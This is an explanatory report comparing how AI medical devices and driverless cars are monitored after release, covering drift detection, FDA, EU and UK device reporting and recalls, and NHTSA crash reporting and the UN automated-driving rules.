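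The researchers simulated a sudden loss of accuracy in twelve scenarios and compared how quickly several CUSUM charts detected it. The uncorrected chart was the fastest when the loss affected all patients, partly because follow-up had already reduced the share of warnings that seemed correct. In some other scenarios it was among the slowest.

One correction gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. If only one in five similar patients went without follow-up, each of those patients counts five times. This method becomes harder to use as doctors trust the model more, and it fails when they almost always follow it, because hardly any high-risk patients then go without follow-up. Assigning follow-up at random, with known probabilities, removes the need to estimate the weights. But it sped up detection only when the model had become less accurate for patients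 who received follow-up, and it may be hard to justify to patients.

The most reliable chart in the simulations compared predicted risks directly with results, given the treatment each patient had received, to find groups in which the model was overconfident. It needs no weights and works with ordinary records. But it still relies on the records containing every reason for the doctors' choices, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

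The operator also needs to know whether the model or something outside it caused a drift, since retraining may suit one case and worsen the other. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for telling the two apart.

### Who holds the data

Each signal needs different data, and often no single organisation has all of it.

| Signal | Diagnostic tool | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
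| Written conditions | The hospital has patient records and scanner settings | The maker has the sensor readings |
| Comparison with training data | The hospital has the new images, the maker the training images | The maker has both |
| Outputs | The hospital has them, and sometimes the maker | The maker has them |
| Confirmed errors | The treating hospital has them, and may not be the one that used the tool | The maker, police, road crews and other witnesses each have some |

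The maker of a diagnostic tool may not learn that a hospital has upgraded a scanner, and the hospital usually cannot see the training images. The hospital can instead summarise its own images with a separate model, as Luis and colleagues did with one from Microsoft. Their check marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other problems with the image.

A robotaxi maker is better placed to detect a shift, but it depends on outsiders, such as Austin's school district, to identify errors that its own system does not flag.

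Privacy rules limit how far hospitals can share patient data. In the system that Luis and colleagues tested, each hospital processed its own images and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. The system deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days. At one of the two trusts, the researchers went to collect the data too late and lost that site's input and output results. Under a 30-day limit, the outputs of the diagnostic tool that Kopanitsa studied could be deleted before the diagnoses needed to check them arrived.

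## How medical devices are watched after release

US law requires hospitals and makers to report when a medical device may have hurt someone, but it does not generally require them to test devices for drift. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, relies heavily on these reports to monitor products already in use.

### A missed case in the United States

The software in the earlier example moves suspected collapsed lungs to the front of the radiologist's queue. Suppose it fails to flag one. The image waits six hours, and by then the patient needs emergency surgery.

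Someone at the hospital first has to suspect the software. This may not happen, because an X-ray that the software missed looks like any other unflagged image in the queue, and a busy night would explain the delay just as well. If staff do suspect it, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the hospital to report, within ten working days, any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. The hospital reports deaths to both the maker and the FDA. It reports serious injuries to the maker, or to the FDA if it does not know who the maker is. Doctors' own practices have no such duty, because the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* excludes them from its definition of a reporting facility.

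The maker then has 30 calendar days to report the injury to the FDA, or five working days if the public needs immediate protection from a substantial risk. In an ordinary case, the FDA could learn of the injury about six weeks after the hospital did.

If the radiologist had found the collapsed lung in time, the hospital would not have had to report anything. The maker would have had to report the case only if it learned of the miss and the software had malfunctioned in a way likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The regulations define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If the specification says that the software catches 90% of collapsed lungs, the maker can reasonably treat one miss as part of the expected 10%.

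Reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. FDA staff can question the maker or inspect its premises. In most recalls, the maker decides to correct or withdraw the product and notifies the FDA. The FDA can also order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm or death. *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, notes that a recall does not necessarily mean users must stop using the product.

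Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order further study of certain devices, including those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. The maker has 30 days to propose a plan and must start collecting data within 15 months of the order. Such a study could establish whether the software still catches 90% of collapsed lungs. But the FDA first needs some reason to suspect a problem, and a handful of reports may not be enough.

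### Why event reports miss a gradual decline

The reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. A single report of a broken part can be informative. Suppose a sound battery fails once in 100,000 uses and a battery from a faulty batch fails once in 100. A failure is then 1,000 times as likely with a faulty battery, so even one is a strong reason to investigate.

Now suppose the X-ray software's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It misses 20% of collapsed lungs instead of 10%, so a miss is only twice as likely as before. As calculated earlier, a hospital would need about 69 confirmed cases to detect this fall reliably. A report describes one case, and nobody files reports about the 80% that the software still catches.

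*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no individual prediction is clearly wrong. A device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 of them have the disease. An 80% estimate implies that about 20% of such patients are healthy, so any one of the 70 healthy patients could be in that 20%. The error becomes obvious only when someone looks at the whole group, and the reporting form has no place to record an error across a group.

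No one has to tell the FDA how many times a device was used, so analysts can't calculate a failure rate from the reports alone, just as they couldn't from Waymo's incident counts without the miles driven. A device may also have many reports because its maker is conscientious about filing them. And doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it without filing a report.

Babic and colleagues examined how the system had worked in practice by linking 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. All the devices had come through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Neither reads medical images, although radiology accounts for 78% of cleared AI devices, according to *1,357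 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Imaging AI probably makes more mistakes than are reported, likely because users notice a wrong glucose reading more easily than a missed shadow on a scan.

The reports often lacked basic facts, and they lacked them more often than reports on medical devices in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on medical devices in general |
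|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Location matters more for AI than for most products, because a model may fail in one setting and work well in another. If several clinics reported that too many patients were being recalled after a scanner upgrade like the one in Aberdeen, an analyst using these records could not tell whether the reports came from similar settings.

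The categories were unreliable too. The form offers only malfunction, injury and death, and 91% of the reports were malfunctions. Two were deaths, both among users of the glucose meter, and both reports indicated no link between the device and the death. In another case, a patient whose heart analysis came back negative later developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. It was right to report a case that might have involved its device, but anyone who counts injuries in the database will attribute this one to the AI.

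Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every three months on significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use their devices. This would give the FDA information that injury reports lack. Makers cannot report changes they do not know about, such as the Aberdeen upgrade, so Babic and colleagues also want them to monitor for changes.

### What recalls reveal

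Recalls are a stronger signal than reports, because someone has already decided that the product needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). They counted each recall number once for every device it covered, so one fault could appear several times. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The study had no separate category for drift, so recalls caused by drift would probably be counted among these errors.

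Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That figure exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because many AI devices were new and had not been in use long enough for a late recall. The researchers' survival analysis, which allows for this, estimates that 3.4% of devices have a first recall in their first year, 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The risk is therefore highest at the start, which suggests that many of these products were faulty on release or that their makers had not tested them in the right conditions. Gradual drift, if detected, would tend to produce later recalls.

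Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investor pressure may lead to hurried launches. Large companies may also have more users to find faults and more staff to process a recall, and the study's data are not enough to separate these explanations.

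A later study found weaker evidence that clinically validated devices are recalled less often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices to August 2024 and, using a different source for recalls, found that makers had recalled 43. Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But in a statistical model that adjusted for other features, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device with no reported problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Testing a device on patients before release is sensible, but these figures do not show how many recalls it would prevent.

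Devices that combined software with hardware had a higher recall rate (12.1%) than standalone software (2.1%), so some recalls of "AI devices" probably concern hardware such as a cable or a casing. Problems with how people used the device were also associated with recalls. Ren and colleagues found such problems in the records of 31 devices, and makers had recalled 12 of those devices. In these cases, the written domain may have been sound but people worked outside it, as some drivers did with Tesla's Autopilot.

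They also searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found no entry in either for 826 of the 903 devices. Makers had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. The search relied on matching product names, so it may have missed some entries. Even so, a hospital that found no reports about its AI tool could not safely conclude that the tool had no problems.

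Missing validation makes a device harder to monitor, even if it does not lead to a recall, because monitoring needs a baseline. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of AI devices at the time of approval. For another quarter, according to the records, nobody had done one. Only about a quarter of the studies gave results by age. If a hospital's patients get older and the tool seems to perform worse, staff may have no earlier figure for older patients to compare it with.

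### The same case in Europe and Britain

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to write a surveillance plan before the device goes on sale. The plan sets out what information the maker will collect and which indicators and thresholds will make it reconsider the balance of benefit and risk. For the X-ray software, the maker could plan to check 100 confirmed cases of collapsed lung from each of five hospitals every six months, and to investigate if sensitivity at any hospital falls below 85%. The regulation does not require anything so specific, however, and a maker can choose indicators that would reveal little, such as the number of complaints.

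When the software misses the collapsed lung, the maker must report a serious incident to the national authority. EU law leaves it to member states to encourage hospitals to report, and national rules differ. The maker's deadlines are shorter than in the United States:

| Type of event | Maker's deadline in the US | Maker's deadline in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days, if it needs immediate action | 2 days |
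| Death or unexpected serious deterioration in a patient's health | 30 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 30 days | 15 days |

The EU definition of an incident covers a deterioration in a device's performance as well as a malfunction, so it fits a slow loss of accuracy better than the American wording. Makers must also report any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents. Both rules still require someone to recognise the individual misses and report them. If a fault needs correcting in devices already in use, the maker sends users a field safety notice. These notices are as sparse as the American reports. Ren and colleagues found 179 of them, concerning only 39 of their 903 devices.

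The maker must also write a periodic safety update report, at least every year for higher-risk devices and every two years for medium-risk ones. Most diagnostic software falls into one of these groups. The report must include sales figures, an estimate of how many people the device is used on and, where practicable, how often it is used. MAUDE lacks these figures, which are needed to calculate incident rates. For most software, the report goes to the notified body, the independent organisation that certified the device. Authorities can see it on request, but hospitals and researchers usually cannot. Two years is also a long interval given that the calibration of the intensive-care model Kopanitsa studied had clearly worsened within six months.

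Clinical follow-up is the part of the EU system best suited to finding drift. The maker must keep collecting clinical data from ordinary use or justify not doing so. For the X-ray software, this could mean comparing its results with confirmed diagnoses at several hospitals. But the law also accepts looser methods, such as reviewing published research and asking users for feedback, which are unlikely to reveal a fall in sensitivity of a few percentage points. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, notes that the regulation does not specify how to carry out studies of AI devices. It also finds that developers mostly validate their models on data resembling the training data, which is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

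In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. The proposal would give makers 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents outside the most urgent categories, and would let them update their periodic reports less often. The changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them. The longer deadline would probably do little harm in cases of drift, because two extra weeks hardly matter when a decline has taken a year. Less frequent periodic reports would matter more, since those reports cover groups of patients rather than single events.

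Britain strengthened its rules on 16 June 2025. They apply in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Makers must now have a surveillance plan, write periodic reports and look for trends. Their deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency are 2, 10 and 15 days, the same as in the EU. The rules also cover devices sold in Britain based on EU certification. Their main weakness, as in the EU system, is that the maker chooses most of the measurements. If the EU adopts the Commission's proposal, Britain will have the stricter deadline for many incidents.

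### The FDA asks how to measure performance

In September 2025, the FDA acknowledged a gap in its present methods. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) stated that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices behave in changing conditions. The agency asked six groups of questions about performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, triggers for further checks, user behaviour, and practical obstacles. It was most interested in methods that hospitals and makers already used on a large scale, and it stressed that it was not proposing new policy.

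The law firm Covington notes that the FDA's earlier guidance on evidence from ordinary care dealt mostly with one-off studies, whereas the request concerned continuous monitoring. Unlike a one-off study, which needs a budget and an end date, continuous monitoring needs a permanent supply of correct diagnoses that someone has to pay for every year.

Hospitals and makers disagreed about who should be responsible for monitoring devices after release. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association argued that makers must be responsible for the continuing quality of what they sell, because hospitals often cannot examine how a model works. It asked the FDA to set standards for makers, including performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. It also suggested adding fields to the reporting form for a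 model's stability and for differences between the training data and actual patients. Under its proposal, riskier devices would get closer monitoring. The association warned that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients may lack the staff to monitor AI at all.

AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, wanted to keep the existing rules. It told the FDA that the agency's quality-management regulations already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that extra requirements could harm safety and innovation, as MedTech Dive reported. Like the hospitals, AdvaMed favoured a risk-based approach, and it is right that one method will not suit every device. A tool that measures bone angles does not need the same checks as one that looks for strokes. But the quality regulations leave a gap, because a design change prompts the maker to verify the product again, and drift can occur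 without a design change. Lenz (2026), a regulatory specialist, makes this point about generative AI in *Regulating a Moving Target*, and it applies equally to a fixed model whose patients or scanners have changed.

The hospital association also asked the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not cover certain software that supports clinical decisions. US law excludes such software from the definition of a medical device if a clinician can independently review its recommendations. Excluding these tools from monitoring would spare hospitals some work, but they can drift too, and the duty to report injuries covers only products that are legally devices.

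The FDA has not yet turned the replies into binding rules. Its draft guidance of January 2025 had already recommended that makers plan how to monitor AI devices after release, as Healthcare Dive noted. That guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Such guidance does not bind makers.

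In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can produce different outputs from the same input. According to Lenz, the paper suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests at intervals, clinicians could review a sample of outputs, and software could check for declining performance. The sample review is the most promising for detecting drift, because it checks recent cases against a clinician's judgement and doesn't depend on anyone noticing an injury. A benchmark with fixed questions will reveal changes in the model but not in the patients.

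The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients might get useful devices sooner, and some faults appear only in ordinary use. However, the exchange makes sense only if the monitoring works, and the record of event reporting gives little reason for confidence. Lenz says the FDA has offered this kind of exchange before and has been reluctant to go through with it. New monitoring duties might also need new legislation, a question that the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly leaves open. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the FDA's aim in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warned that badly judged rules could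 delay patients' access to helpful tools.

The most practical step so far is a contract to collect data from hospitals. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced that the FDA had hired it to monitor how AI devices perform in actual use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the plan in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) says that ECRI will work with US hospitals to develop a way of measuring devices over time, and that it has opened its existing network for reporting device problems to reports about AI. Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) adds that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish the results on public dashboards, and recruit hospitals until March 2027.

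If the hospitals record how often they use each device and confirm enough diagnoses, ECRI could calculate error rates, which nobody can do from MAUDE. It could also compare sites and find a model that fails only with certain scanners or patients. But the hospitals with the staff to take part are likely to be large and well equipped, so the results may be a poor guide to how the same software performs at a small rural hospital with an older scanner.

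## How vehicles are watched after release, compared with medical devices

The FDA examines most AI devices before hospitals can buy them, but NHTSA does not approve cars before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog from the law firm Covington. A state may require a permit, as California does, but no federal official has to approve a driverless car's ODD before it starts carrying passengers. NHTSA acts when a vehicle on the road appears to have a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, so it depends on hearing about problems early.

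### Crash reports

NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply only to the companies NHTSA has named, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least within their ODD. They also cover "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human driver must supervise.

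A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The window catches cases in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline depends on the result:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
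| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The five days are calendar days and start when the company receives notice of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. A late or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day per violation. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a wall.

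In 2025, NHTSA stopped asking for reports of the minor collisions in the last row. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting scheme, the agency says that after reading thousands of reports it expects little useful information from "fender benders". That is probably true of single reports, but a rise in the number of drivers bumping into stationary robotaxis could be an early sign that a new software release makes the vehicles stop too readily, and such a rise is now harder to detect.

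The order also excludes dangerous events without a collision. Waymo reported no collisions when its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times last autumn, so the order probably did not require a report on any of these incidents. The same applies to a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, many proposing changes to what companies must report, and decided to keep the order as it is. It argued that reporting near-misses would add to companies' work. NHTSA can still investigate events without a crash, but it has to learn about them some other way.

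The most useful field on the form for studying operating domains records whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. A crash inside the ODD suggests that the definition or the system is wrong, while a crash outside it suggests that the system failed to keep the car within its limits. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep this answer confidential, along with the software version and parts of the written account. The field is also of little use when the ODD is very broad. Waymo's approved domain in California covers nearly every road and kind of weather, so the answer for its cars there would almost always be yes. NHTSA has declined to ask for a more detailed classification, saying it can request one during an investigation.

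The reports also omit the number of miles driven. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,700 for Level 2 systems, but nobody can tell from these totals which is safer or whether either is improving. The agency describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and says it was never designed for comparing companies. It publishes the data every month, after removing personal details and confidential business information, and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

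### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's investigators look for patterns in crash reports, owners' complaints, police reports and the news. If they find one, they can open a preliminary evaluation and require the maker to hand over records, including the mileage that the crash reports lack. If the evidence still suggests a problem, they move on to an engineering analysis, which may involve tests and comparisons with similar vehicles. NHTSA can then ask the maker to recall the vehicles. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after giving the maker a chance to answer the evidence. The maker can contest the order in court, but makers nearly always agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one.

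Many recalls start with the maker's own findings. Once a maker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to file a report with NHTSA describing the fault, the vehicles affected and the events that led to the decision. It must also notify the owners and repair the vehicles for free. These duties apply even if there has been no crash. Because the five days start only when the maker decides there is a defect, it can delay the report by putting off that decision, although NHTSA can penalise a maker that should have decided sooner.

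A recall query is an investigation into an earlier recall. NHTSA uses it to check whether the remedy worked and whether the recall covered enough vehicles, as it has done with Waymo's school-bus update and Tesla's Autopilot warnings.

### When the remedy is already installed

A vehicle recall doesn't always require cars to return to a garage. When Waymo filed its school-bus recall, every affected car had already been running the new software for about three weeks. To a passenger, such a recall can look like paperwork about a problem that no longer exists.

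The filing still puts on record that the earlier software had a safety defect, how many vehicles ran it and when the company first knew. It also gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check later. If makers could fix safety defects without reporting them, nobody outside the company would know what to look for if the fault came back.

Regulators usually measure a recall's success by the share of vehicles repaired, because the hard part of fixing a faulty air bag is getting owners to bring their cars in. This measure is less useful for robotaxis. A company can update every affected car within days, but the share updated doesn't measure whether the new software works. Waymo installed its June 2026 freeway update in every affected car, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

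A better measure would be how often the fault occurs per encounter, before and after the update. Suppose cars illegally pass 30 of the 10,000 stopped school buses they meet before an update and 12 of 20,000 afterwards. The rate has fallen by 80%, from 3 per 1,000 to 0.6 per 1,000, although 12 new violations would look bad in the news. If the cars had met only 4,000 buses after the update, 12 violations would mean the rate was still 3 per 1,000 and the update had achieved nothing. A maker could include the numbers of violations and encounters in its recall report, and NHTSA can demand them in a recall query.

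Through recalls, NHTSA learns of updates that repair known safety defects, but it does not approve updates in advance, so it has no routine opportunity to stop one that introduces a defect. The school-bus fault, for example, began with an ordinary software release.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards, adopted two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. They have different legal force because they belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement and applies in places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and serves as a template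 for national rules.

According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 agreement should begin a process to adopt some or all of the template, and should notify WP.29 in writing if it concludes that it cannot. The template does not bind American companies unless NHTSA makes its own rule. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on work zones, safety cases and continuous monitoring, and is taking comments until July 2027.

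Under both sets of rules, the maker must show in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". For example, a maker might claim that its car stays out of closed motorway lanes. It would then identify how the car could enter one and support its argument with evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Authorities also audit the maker's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the product's life. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will also check whether the maker's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee. A thorough auditor would ask about road works even if the ODD did not mention them.

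At a meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach makes sense for a product that nobody can test in every situation, but it depends heavily on the auditors. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a car that one lenient authority has approved can be sold in many countries.

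The monitoring requirements go well beyond American crash reports. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the reportable events as collisions, operation outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. Makers must report critical events promptly, send a follow-up within 30 days where the rules require one, and submit safety-performance data every year. Each vehicle must also carry a device that stores data about automated driving. The EU's existing rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require makers to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities.

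Emergency manoeuvres and departures from the ODD can come to light before anyone gets hurt, so they are valuable additions. But an authority that judged makers by their number of departures would reward broad ODD definitions over more careful ones. Suppose one maker's ODD is "motorways" and another's is "motorways without active road works". If both cars drive into the same road works, only the second has left its ODD. Its maker has to report a departure, while the first maker may have nothing to report unless its car collides or makes an emergency manoeuvre.

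### Learning, timing and unfinished business

The UN rules are written for cars whose software does not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour. Makers can still collect data from their cars, train a new version centrally and send it out as an update. Because cars with the same version should behave in the same way, a maker can combine their records for surveillance. If each car learned from the streets it drove on, the cars' behaviour could gradually diverge, and evidence about one would be less useful for judging the rest.

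UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a formal notice of 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. A document to help authorities interpret the rules was due for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

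The working group also left several questions for a second phase. In May 2026 it listed a standard way of describing ODDs among the matters the original rules did not address, and in-service monitoring among those that needed improvement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A standard description would help in the motorway example, because an authority could require every maker to state whether its ODD includes road works. The list also includes "system updates and thresholds", which presumably concerns how large a change must be before an authority has to review it again.

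A new group will take up this work at a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. Its work, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes leading metrics, which are measurements that warn of crashes before they happen. The European Commission has presented early research on these metrics, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and the time left before a collision did so with an AUROC of 0.83. These are good results, but distinguishing a crash from normal driving is easier than predicting next year's crash rate, and a driverless car may not keep the same distances as a human driver does.

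The group will also consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan has raised the concern that investigators may struggle to find out why such a system failed or to reproduce the failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 can apply to these systems without treating them as a special case, but they are still discussing retraining and explanations of failures. In its recall reports, Waymo could attribute failures to a particular change to a prediction method or a conflict between two priorities. If a single network makes every decision, a maker may be able to say only that the new version fails less often than the old one. That would make it even more important to measure the failure rate after each update.

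### Medicine and vehicles side by side

The clearest comparison is within the United States, where one country has built two quite different systems:

| | AI medical devices | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The FDA authorises most devices | No federal approval; makers certify their own vehicles, and some states require permits |
| What triggers a report | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | A crash while the driving system was in use or within 30 seconds of its use |
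| Speed | 10 working days for hospitals, then usually 30 days for makers | 5 days for serious crashes, up to about six weeks for minor ones |
| Knowledge of total use | Nobody has to tell the FDA | The operator knows the mileage, and NHTSA can demand it in an investigation |
| Central view of the fleet | Usually none, because data are spread across hospitals | The operator has one |
| Power to order a change | The FDA can order a recall if serious harm or death is likely | NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect |
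| Public access to data | A public database, often without the date or place of the event | Monthly crash files, with some fields withheld, and detailed recall reports |
| Treatment of gradual decline | No general duty to test for it; the FDA can order a study of certain devices | No general duty to test for it; NHTSA may investigate if it sees a pattern |

Europe differs most from this in the first and last rows. Cars under UN Regulation No. 185 will need approval before sale, as medical devices do. Makers of both will have to submit regular reports covering more than individual accidents.

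### What medicine could borrow

Medicine can learn most from NHTSA's rule for when a crash must be reported. A car company has to determine only whether its system was in use, not whether it caused the crash, whereas a hospital has to suspect the software before it reports a problem.

The FDA could define a similar trigger for diagnostic software. A hospital might report every patient who needs emergency treatment for a collapsed lung within a day of an X-ray that the software did not flag. Nobody would have to decide who was at fault, and the hospital's computer could compile the list. A hospital that sees 50 collapsed lungs a year would file at most about 5 reports if the software catches 90% of them, and at most about 10 if it catches 80%. One hospital could not tell whether such a small difference was due to chance, but across 100 similar hospitals the total could rise from about 500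 to about 1,000, which would be easy to detect. The reports would also need to identify the hospital and the scanner so that a failure at a single site could be found.

This would produce many more reports than the FDA receives now. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports on AI devices over 14 years, while NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports every year. The difference suggests that a simple trigger captures cases that a judgement about blame would leave out, though it doesn't measure danger, because cars crash for many reasons unrelated to their software. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours, which a carmaker can handle more easily than a small hospital, so the change would almost require automatic reporting.

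Reports on medical AI could also improve. They often lack basic facts, whereas NHTSA requires companies to fill in every field on its form and to explain why if they cannot answer a question. The required fields for medical AI could include the scanner's model and software version, which would have pointed directly to the cause in Aberdeen.

### What vehicle regulators could borrow

The most useful FDA practice for NHTSA to adopt would be requiring manufacturers to report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. A driverless car entering a lane where people are working seems to fit that description well, but NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require a report unless there is an impact.

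NHTSA's objection about extra work is reasonable if the duty covers every near-miss, because a car might brake hard many times a day. The objection is much weaker if the duty covers only a short list of dangerous acts, such as entering a closed lane or passing a stopped school bus. Waymo described 24 closed-lane events in its 2026 recall filings. Reporting each one individually would have taken 48 hours of staff time, at two hours per report.

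Detection is the harder problem. A car that does not recognise a closed lane may also fail to record that it entered one. For medical devices, US law partly addresses this problem by requiring hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to report problems. Vehicle regulators could create a similar channel for road crews, police and school districts, who already witness these events. NHTSA accepts complaints from anyone, but Austin's school district had to take the initiative to document its cases, and a smaller district might not have done so. A voluntary form with a few required fields would probably be enough, because these witnesses have good reason to use it.

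Vehicles also lack published performance figures like those that give some medical devices a baseline. For example, there is no such figure for how often a robotaxi handles a closed lane correctly. Publishing one would help regulators recognise a decline, but it could also weaken their position, because a car company might argue that an illegal pass of a school bus was within its stated error rate. American vehicle law has an advantage here, because NHTSA can consider whether a risk is unreasonable regardless of the maker's specification.

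### Where the analogy fails

A robotaxi company can change every car within days because the fleet runs the same few software versions. The maker of a diagnostic tool may have thousands of hospital customers, each with its own scanners, patients and settings. In Aberdeen, two versions of the scanner software needed different thresholds, so a single correction sent to every hospital would have helped some and harmed others. Making changes as fast as a robotaxi recall could therefore be dangerous in medicine unless each hospital first checked them on its own cases.

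Central control has a drawback for cars as well. A faulty release can reach thousands of cars almost at once, whereas hospitals tend to install and adjust software at different times. The first few failures in a car fleet therefore need a fast response, because every other car may have the same fault. In a hospital network, it is often more urgent to find out which sites share the conditions that caused the failure.

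Failures also take different amounts of time to discover in the two fields. A crash is usually obvious within seconds, so a five-day deadline is realistic, but the same deadline would do little for a missed cancer that takes years to appear.

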